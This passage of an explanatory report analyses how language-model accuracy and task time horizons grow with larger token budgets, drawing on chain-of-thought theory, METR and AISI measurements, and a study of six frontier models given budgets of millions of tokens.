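and the gain from T to 10T is the share of tasks whose minimum lies between the two. A model that scores 20% with 100 tokens and gains ten points per tenfold step is one for which a tenth of the tasks need between 100 and 1,000 tokens, another tenth between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. AISI explains its smooth curves this way, with each larger budget reaching another slice of tasks. On its cybersecurity tests, about 8% of tasks were first solved with budgets of ten million total tokens or more.

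The direct evidence for such minimums comes from much shorter answers. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) tested five models on three sets of mathematics questions with 31 different instructions, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" or a limit on words. In 29 of its 31 answers to one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right if it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong if it wrote fewer. Across all the questions, a threshold of this kind correctly classified 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong. The style of writing mattered less than the length. On one set, GPT-4o scored 79% using only numbers and equations, with 222 tokens per answer, and 81% reasoning normally, with 586.

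Those percentages somewhat overstate the evidence for the idea. Lee and colleagues chose each question's threshold to fit the same 31 answers they then classified, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits perfectly whatever the reason. Still, the thresholds also reproduced each instruction's overall accuracy to within about 6%.

In theory, problems should need a minimum number of tokens, because transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can do only a limited amount of work per token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the kinds of problem a transformer can solve depend on how fast the number of reasoning steps can grow with the length of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of the input length, written reasoning adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model gains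 a clear new ability. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length (polynomially), the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that, for some problems, a simplified transformer needs a chain of thought at least proportional to the length of the input. Each attention unit in this transformer attends to one earlier position at a time. The problems include deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, multiplying, finding a median and checking whether a network contains a path between two points. They also trained small transformers on the even-or-odd problem with strings of up to 500 digits, leaving out some of the written steps. The models still did well when they wrote down about every third step, but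 not when they skipped many more.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar bounds with a different simplification, which limits how much information can pass from one part of the text to the rest while the model produces one token. If the chain of thought is too short, one can construct two inputs that have different answers but give the model the same information at every step. The model then gives both inputs the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

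They also point out that, by a standard theorem about computing time, for any chosen power of the input size, some problems have a minimum chain of thought that grows that fast. The theory therefore allows minimum lengths to spread over five or more tenfold steps.

If a task needs a chain of thought of some minimum length, splitting the tokens among many shorter attempts doesn't generally remove that requirement. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a chain of thought can raise a transformer's accuracy above what it could reach without one only if later tokens depend on earlier ones, in a sequence that lengthens with the input. Small transformers trained on one such task fell from perfect accuracy to chance when the chain was erased.

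These proofs concern growth rates and worst cases for models without tools, so they don't give the minimum for any particular exam question. Models also use far more tokens than they need. On lists of 101 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on a number-matching problem that GPT-5.2 solved almost perfectly in about 200 words. A measured curve therefore depends on how many tokens a particular model needs given its habits, which can be well above any theoretical limit. The theory makes it plausible that minimums exist, but gives no reason why equally many tasks should fall into each tenfold range.

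### Equally hard tasks produce a jump

A steady gain therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Suppose we keep only the evenly spread problems from the example with p between 0.001 and 0.01. Coverage is then 4% after ten attempts, 30% after 100 and 90% after 1,000. With the same model, the largest gain from a tenfold increase is now 60 points instead of 20. If all the problems had the same p, it would be about 70 points. With serial work and a strict minimum length, accuracy could go from zero to 100% at a single token budget.

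Tomlinson and colleagues found something close to such a jump. They gave GPT-5.2 yes-or-no problems of equal size, turned off its internal reasoning and told it how many words of working to write. On the largest number-matching and network problems, its accuracy was only part of the way from guessing to perfect with 50 or 100 words, but nearly perfect with 200.

The same model can also produce very different curves on different tests. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted the 127 GSM8K problems that Singh and Singh examined, its success rate was above 20% on all but one. Twenty attempts at each of those 126 would almost certainly solve nearly all of them. The remaining problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and takes about 770 attempts on average, so the curve rises steeply, flattens, and then rises again by less than a percentage point. On CodeContests, the same model had solved only 38%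 of the problems after 10,000 attempts.

Both p and the minimum length also depend on the model. If a better model multiplied every small p by ten, the curve would move one tenfold step to the left and keep its shape, much as Brown and colleagues found within model families. If it improved most on the hardest problems, the problems would become closer in difficulty and the curve would become steeper. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) describes an effect of this kind in an exactly solvable mathematical model, in which training reduces the share of very hard cases.

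Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that real tests so often contain the right mixture of problems because people who build benchmarks deliberately vary the difficulty, avoiding too many problems that are trivial or hopeless. They also suspect that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. Both explanations seem likely, but neither guarantees that the next test will behave the same way. A company whose tasks are all about equally hard for a model could see almost no benefit from one tenfold increase in tokens and a very large benefit from the next.

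Extending the line past the measured range means guessing how many harder problems the test contains. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes that guess by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates on individual problems, then using it to calculate coverage at much larger numbers of attempts. This can work well if the distribution has the right shape. But a problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts could have a true success rate of one in 50 or one in a million, and the model will soon solve it only if the rate is near the higher figure.

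Singh and Singh calculated how much this matters for four sets of results from the 10,000-attempt data. They found the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results of only 16 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. The highest rate in that range was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case, and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst, on MATH. Making more attempts at each problem narrows the range, but that means running at least some of the large numbers of attempts that the forecast was supposed to avoid.

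## How gains in accuracy compound over long tasks

On a test of separate questions, gains in accuracy add up, because a mistake on one question does no harm to the next. When the steps of a task depend on one another, their chances of success multiply instead. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p however the others went, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then

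success on the whole task = p^n

A model that is 90% accurate per step completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points per step therefore raises the completion rate by 70 points.

To find the longest task that the model completes half the time, set p^n to 0.5 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate then doubles the length of task the model can manage.

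| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 1.9 steps |
| 80% | 1% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

The early percentage points of accuracy add very little to success on long tasks. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 20% to 70% as it goes from generating 100 tokens to ten million, its chance of getting ten steps right in a row rises from one in ten million to 3%, and most of that gain comes from the last tenfold increase in tokens.

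The LessWrong post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* uses this arithmetic to defend spending exponentially more compute for steady gains in accuracy, arguing that most economic value comes from long tasks, where small gains per step compound. In a comment, nostalgebraist objected to the post calling the growth exponential, since p^n is a polynomial in p, and derived the formula for the length of the longest feasible task. That length does grow faster than linearly as p rises. The compounding is still easy to overstate, because going from 90% to 91% accuracy per step triples the chance of completing 100 steps but only raises it from 0.003% to 0.008%.

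The effect of extra tokens on task length also depends on how they change p, the accuracy per step. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes tasks of 6.6 steps half the time. If each tenfold increase in tokens cuts its errors by 30%, five increases raise that length to 41 steps. If each increase instead triples the odds of success on a step, five raise it to about 1,500. If each adds ten percentage points, p reaches 100% after the first increase and the formula gives tasks of unlimited length, which is another reason not to extrapolate a linear trend to a perfect test score.

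### A task with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how long models can keep going on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model was given one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

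The first experiment tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and requiring them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones with almost the same first-turn score, which a one-step benchmark would not have shown.

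A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Their accuracy fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the whole history was correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest next text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse after a faulty one.

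Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them handle each turn independently. Removing the history helped ordinary models as well. Telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

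Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into a single turn and found the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tried managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

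By the p^n formula, completing 120 steps with 80% success requires 99.81% accuracy per step, and completing 2,176 steps requires 99.99%. GPT-5 therefore needed less than 0.2 points more accuracy per step than Gemini to complete tasks 18 times as long. Taking a majority vote over parallel attempts increased the length of the tasks only slightly. The experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, not a series of token budgets, so it doesn't measure the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A sum is also easier to split up than most work, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

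### A constant failure rate

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps that one can count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long a skilled human takes. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by Ord, carries the p^n model over to this scale by assuming that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

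success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the half-life, which is also the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the length of task it completes half the time, at 59 minutes. If the risk of failure is constant, that corresponds to 1.2% per minute. A constant risk also predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is only a seventieth of the 50% horizon. On METR's 170 tasks, the constant rate fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from mistakes.

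People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting earlier failures. The result could also come from pooling people with different abilities.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve from the study of survival times, which one can write as

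success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had about the same k as older ones but a lower failure rate throughout.

The change in k makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of success on an eight-hour task from 0.4% to 9%, but shortens the task that the agent completes 99% of the time from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence.

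### Recovery and repeated mistakes

Differences between tasks, as well as recovery from errors, can make an agent's failure rate per minute fall as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk on every task, nearly all these tasks would have a success rate close to 50%. At greater lengths, the agent's successes come mainly from tasks that happen to suit it, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant.

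Recovering from mistakes can let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 1% of steps then fail for good, and the longest task it completes half the time grows from 7 steps to 69, even though it still makes mistakes on 10% of steps. Spending tokens on running tests or rereading work can have this effect. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

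Self-conditioning makes it harder for a model to recover from mistakes. This makes no difference when one mistake ruins the task, because the task has already failed by the time the first mistake enters the history. But when the model could still repair the damage, mistakes in the history make its next steps less reliable, including the repair itself. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, such as WebShop, a simulated online store. This suggests that long trajectories may benefit from a cleaned-up history as well as from more tokens.

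### Longer horizons at larger budgets

AISI measured how horizons change with the token budget by comparing budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million total tokens per task on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, each of which tests a limited skill. At the larger budget, the estimated 80% horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

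The larger budget is 20 times the smaller one, or 1.3 tenfold steps. A horizon that grows sevenfold over 1.3 steps grows by a factor of 7^(1/1.3), or about 4.5, per step, and one that grows sixfold grows by a factor of about 4. If failures came at a constant rate, each tenfold step that made the horizon four times longer would remove three quarters of the failures per hour of human work.

But extra tokens could have lengthened the horizon without making any step more reliable. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails however well it was doing, and AISI points out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The fourfold gain therefore comes from both fewer fatal mistakes and fewer interrupted runs.

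This estimate may also be a little too high. AISI estimated the horizon at each budget from the rate of successes reached within that budget. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more sparingly and solved more tasks.

If the rate held for five tenfold steps, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1,000 to 1,800. A model that could handle one-minute tasks would then handle tasks of 17 to 30 hours. Extrapolating down five steps from AISI's 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens gives a half-minute horizon at 500 tokens, which is at least believable. Extrapolating up five steps gives a horizon of about 12 working years at five trillion tokens, but no measurement supports that, since the comparison covers only 1.3 of the five steps.

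Raising an agent's success rate on a given task from 50% to 99% requires its horizon to grow 69-fold if the failure rate is constant, or about 1,160-fold if k is 0.6. At the same fourfold gain per tenfold increase in generated tokens, that takes about three tenfold increases in the first case and about five in the second.

### Tokens needed for an hour of human work

AISI also compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any observed agent needed to solve it. The comparison covers 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, attempted by 11. In both sets, the relationship follows a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

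It is unclear which variable the exponent applies to. AISI plots tokens against human time and describes compute as growing in proportion to it, so the natural reading is that tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's examples contradict this, since they range from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1, a week's work should need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the week's work should take only 12 million.

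Going from thousands to billions of tokens is a millionfold increase, which corresponds to tokens growing as human time to the power 1.8. It makes more sense for human time to grow as tokens to the power 0.7 than the reverse. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a week-long task would then take about 340 million. Measured horizons also grew more slowly than the budget, with 20 times the budget allowing tasks only six or seven times as long.

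The table shows what different exponents would mean.

| Tokens grow as human time to the power | Tokens for a task ten times as long | Gain in task length from ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lowest value, natural reading) | 5 times | 27 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1.4 (0.7 the other way round) | 27 times | 5 times |
| 1.6 (AISI's horizons) | 40 times | 4.2 times |
| 1.8 (AISI's examples) | 63 times | 3.6 times |

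Token use probably grows faster than the time a human needs for the task, but we can't tell from these data how much faster. The points scatter widely around the trend, which flattens the fitted line whichever variable is on the vertical axis. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, and many of those are probably long and would need a great many tokens.

Because errors compound, the number of tokens a task needs can be expected to grow faster than its number of steps. With ten times as many steps, each step must fail a tenth as often to keep the same overall chance of success. If one extra check per step catches nine errors out of ten and uses no more tokens than the step itself, the longer task needs at most 20 times as many tokens. If errors fall only in proportion to the tokens spent on each step, each step needs ten times as many tokens and the whole task needs 100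 times as many. AISI's horizons and examples both fall between these two cases.

### Better models and larger budgets

Time horizons have also grown because models have improved, and we can use AISI's figures to examine the two causes separately. The bottom row compares the best current models with the one recent model for which AISI gives separate figures.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the budget |
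|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times |
| Best current models | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |
| Gain from better models | 3 times | 3.5 times | 21 times for both |

The better models gained more from the larger budget, so progress looks faster when evaluators allow more tokens. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold per year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate covers a longer period. Despite the average gains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

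METR's latest results give a similar pace for software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that 50% horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that pace, a gain of 4 to 4.5 times takes seven or eight months. A tenfold larger token budget therefore lengthens horizons very roughly as much as seven or eight months of new models, if 80% horizons on cybersecurity tasks can be compared with 50% horizons on software tasks. Some of METR's trend may itself come from larger token budgets, because METR tries to give each model enough tokens and newer models can make use of more.

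Horizons in hours are very uncertain. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

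Ratios between horizons are probably more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human task times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If AISI's human times were all too long by the same factor, its sixfold and sevenfold gains would still be correct, even though the 2-hour and 14-hour figures would not.

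Equal proportional gains in time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cybersecurity tasks are similar, a fourfold gain per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between 40 minutes and 14 hours, could be quite wrong for shorter tasks.

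Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than any of these. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. For the same models, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out. Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, an agent can't reach 80% success at any length, however many tokens it uses.

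## Measured gains per tenfold increase, from hundreds of tokens to 100 million

No experiment seems to have tested one model on the same set of tasks from 100 tokens to 100 million, so a trend line across that range has to combine results from different models, tasks and ways of counting tokens.

Studies of repeated sampling come closest to covering this range. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Bradley Brown (2025) found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over four orders of magnitude. At 300 tokens per attempt, that would span 300 to three million generated tokens. But coverage doesn't measure how much a single attempt gains from running longer.

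Published benchmark scores are hard to plot against the number of generated tokens because most are reported without a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards for the benchmarks they used. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many answers a model could submit.

### Hundreds to thousands of tokens

At the bottom of the range, accuracy can rise steeply and then level off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which accuracy was 52% with a cap of 256 generated tokens, 92% with a cap of 512, and about 93% with caps of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The first doubling raised accuracy at a rate of 134 points per tenfold increase, while raising the cap beyond 1,024 brought no further gain.

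The curve jumps and then flattens because the answers averaged about 290 tokens. A cap of 256 cut many of them off, while higher caps hardly affected them. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average length by only 1%, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. The flat part of the curve therefore doesn't show how well the model would do after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, since it almost never wrote that many. We would expect such a jump from tasks of similar length. In larger experiments, a model with a budget of ten million tokens may also use only a small part of it.

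### Nineteen open models

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring the computation the models actually used. The study tested 19 open-source models, from about one billion parameters to tens of billions, on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, two sets of competition problems from 2025 (AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once and could write until it filled its context window.

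On every benchmark, accuracy first rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation per question, then flattened. The flattening began below 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question on GSM8K and MATH500, and at much larger amounts of computation on AIME and GPQA.

The number of tokens those operations allow depends on the model's size and the length of the answer. By the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token, 10¹⁶ operations would let a 32-billion-parameter model process about 156,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model 625,000. The real numbers are lower for long answers, because attending to earlier text takes additional computation. Except for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which appear at several reasoning settings, each dot on the chart is a different model, so a move to the right can mean a larger model, a longer answer or both. The chart is useful for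 choosing a model to fit a computing budget, but it doesn't show what happens when one model writes ten times as much.

It does offer some indirect evidence that generating more tokens can make up for a model's smaller size. Several models with one to eight billion parameters matched models of more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less computation. But nearly all the models used more computation on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, most likely because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes. Measuring the effect of extra tokens requires changing the token budget while keeping the questions the same.

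Prucs and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score for each model, dividing its average accuracy by the logarithm of its average computation, and found that it rose between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The score mostly tracks accuracy, because going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations raises the logarithm only from 14 to 15, which lowers the score by about 7% at the same accuracy. They describe the score as the return per order of magnitude, but it isn't the slope of accuracy against the logarithm of computation.

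In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) later looked directly for a change in slope, grouping models by half-year of release and averaging the ten best scores in each band of token use. The curves moved up over time, and on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. But the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend, and every curve eventually flattened.

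These curves also combine results from different models, but Ruiloba Portilla made one comparison within models, using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher throughout, but which model gained more from each extra token depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained five times as much per token as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

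### Six models with budgets in the millions

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, held the models fixed and gave them much larger token budgets. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The main experiment used FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. They capped each trajectory at 5 million total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three.

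They added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity sets, with partly different models. Ten models attempted 71 short challenges with up to 50 million tokens each, and five attempted one long simulated exercise with up to 100 million.

In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple agent program, which used compaction to get past the context window. Each model ran five trajectories per task with oracle feedback and five in which it was told only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers. A trajectory ended when the budget ran out, when a separate judge model judged the last three or more answers equivalent or, with oracle feedback, when an answer was fully correct.

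The scoring was generous. On the pass-or-fail benchmarks, a trajectory counted as a success from its first correct submission onward, even if the model later replaced that submission with a wrong one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the best submission counted. A curve drawn this way can never go down, so it can't show the decline that *When More Thinking Hurts* found. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Those lower rates are closer to what a user would get.

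McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as having plateaued if its growth over the last doubling of the budget, (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2, was below one percentage point per tenfold increase. Here y is the score at a given budget.

They also reported how much scores rose between the budget other evaluators typically use and their own cap. The last column below is each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps. The figures after ± show the spread across models.

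| Benchmark | Total tokens compared | Tenfold steps | Gain in points | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 1.00 | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 0.14 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 1.89 | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | About 1 |
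| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 2.80 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

A gain of ten points per tenfold step is therefore realistic for some tests, at least over a step or two. Over five steps, the measured rates would add 58 points on FrontierMath, 31 on Humanity's Last Exam and about half a point on HealthBench. Only HealthBench's rate was measured over close to three steps.

The TerminalBench rate is the least certain of the larger ones, because it extrapolates from a rise of 1.3 points over a seventh of a step to nine points over a full step. The FrontierMath rate covers a full step but is based on 12 problems. Those problems are public, so the training data for newer models may include some of them. The spread between models is also nearly as large as the average gain.

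These budgets also include text the model reads. If only generated tokens were counted, FrontierMath's gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase could be as high as 23, though compaction probably kept the difference smaller.

### Budgets that models did not use

Most failed trajectories ended long before the cap. Without feedback, 94% of the trajectories on FrontierMath stopped because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 6% ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam 2% ran out, and on HealthBench none did. The HealthBench result therefore shows that these models, in this setup, stopped changing their answers, not that ten million tokens of work on a medical question would be useless.

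On TerminalBench, all six models were still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the ten-million-token cap, and about 34% of trajectories without feedback reached that cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and five million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

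Whether a particular model fell above or below the threshold is weak evidence, because one or two successes can decide it. Each FrontierMath curve for one model and condition comes from 60 trajectories, so a single success in the last doubling of the budget adds 1.7 points, or 5.5 points per tenfold step, far above the threshold. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two such successes among 500 trajectories are enough to exceed it. The TerminalBench result is more convincing because it is the same for all six models.

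The grading probably had a smaller effect. Another language model graded the answers on Humanity's Last Exam. In a check against two stronger models, it accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so the reported scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

### Larger gains in AISI's summary

AISI's July 2026 summary of this work gives much larger figures than the paper, which reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points for software. According to the summary, going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and going up to five million raised it by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks.

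The main reason is the starting budget. TerminalBench normally limits time instead of tokens, with limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues found that their own trajectories had used 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens by those times. For SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators limit the number of turns, the range was 473,000 to 16 million. The paper measures gains from the top of each range, after most of the rise has happened, while the summary measures them from one million tokens.

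The summary's percentages also seem to be relative increases. A rise of 22 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam would be larger than the 11.9 points that the paper found between 64,000 and five million tokens. On FrontierMath, the average score rose 11.7 points to 62.5% at ten million tokens, a relative increase of 23%, which fits the summary well.

Read that way, a 25% increase on software means about 13 points, since both benchmarks ended at around 66%. For TerminalBench, an average gain of 13 points between one and ten million tokens is close to the nine points per tenfold increase measured near the end, so its curve may be fairly straight. For SWE-Bench Pro, a gain of about 13 points followed by one point per tenfold increase means the curve flattens sharply somewhere before 16 million tokens. These are rough inferences, because the 25% is an average over the two benchmarks and one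 may have gained more than the other.

### One long trajectory or ten shorter ones

The gain from a larger budget also depends on how the tokens are divided. McFadyen and colleagues used the same trajectories to compare one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of that budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One trajectory | Ten shorter trajectories | Budget at which ten became better |
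|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

(For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as correct if it scored above the median.)

On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting five million tokens among ten trajectories raised the score by 19 points, while raising the budget of a single trajectory from 64,000 tokens to five million added only 12. The model could thus score well above the single-trajectory plateau with the same number of tokens, provided that someone could recognize the correct answer.

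Tasks that involve tools behaved differently, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, ten trajectories of 100,000 tokens would be a poor substitute for one of a million. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the token budget across several trajectories. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short trajectories than with a single long one at the cap, so their advantage over older models lies partly in continuing to make progress within a single trajectory.

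### What newer models changed

Newer models scored higher at large budgets, as the rank correlations with release date showed earlier. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of the model's trajectories solved it. On those tasks, they measured reliability (the share of trajectories that succeeded) and efficiency (the number of generated tokens needed for a solution).

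They then estimated how each quantity changed with release date for a task of average difficulty. The table converts their estimates into differences between the oldest and newest models tested on each benchmark.

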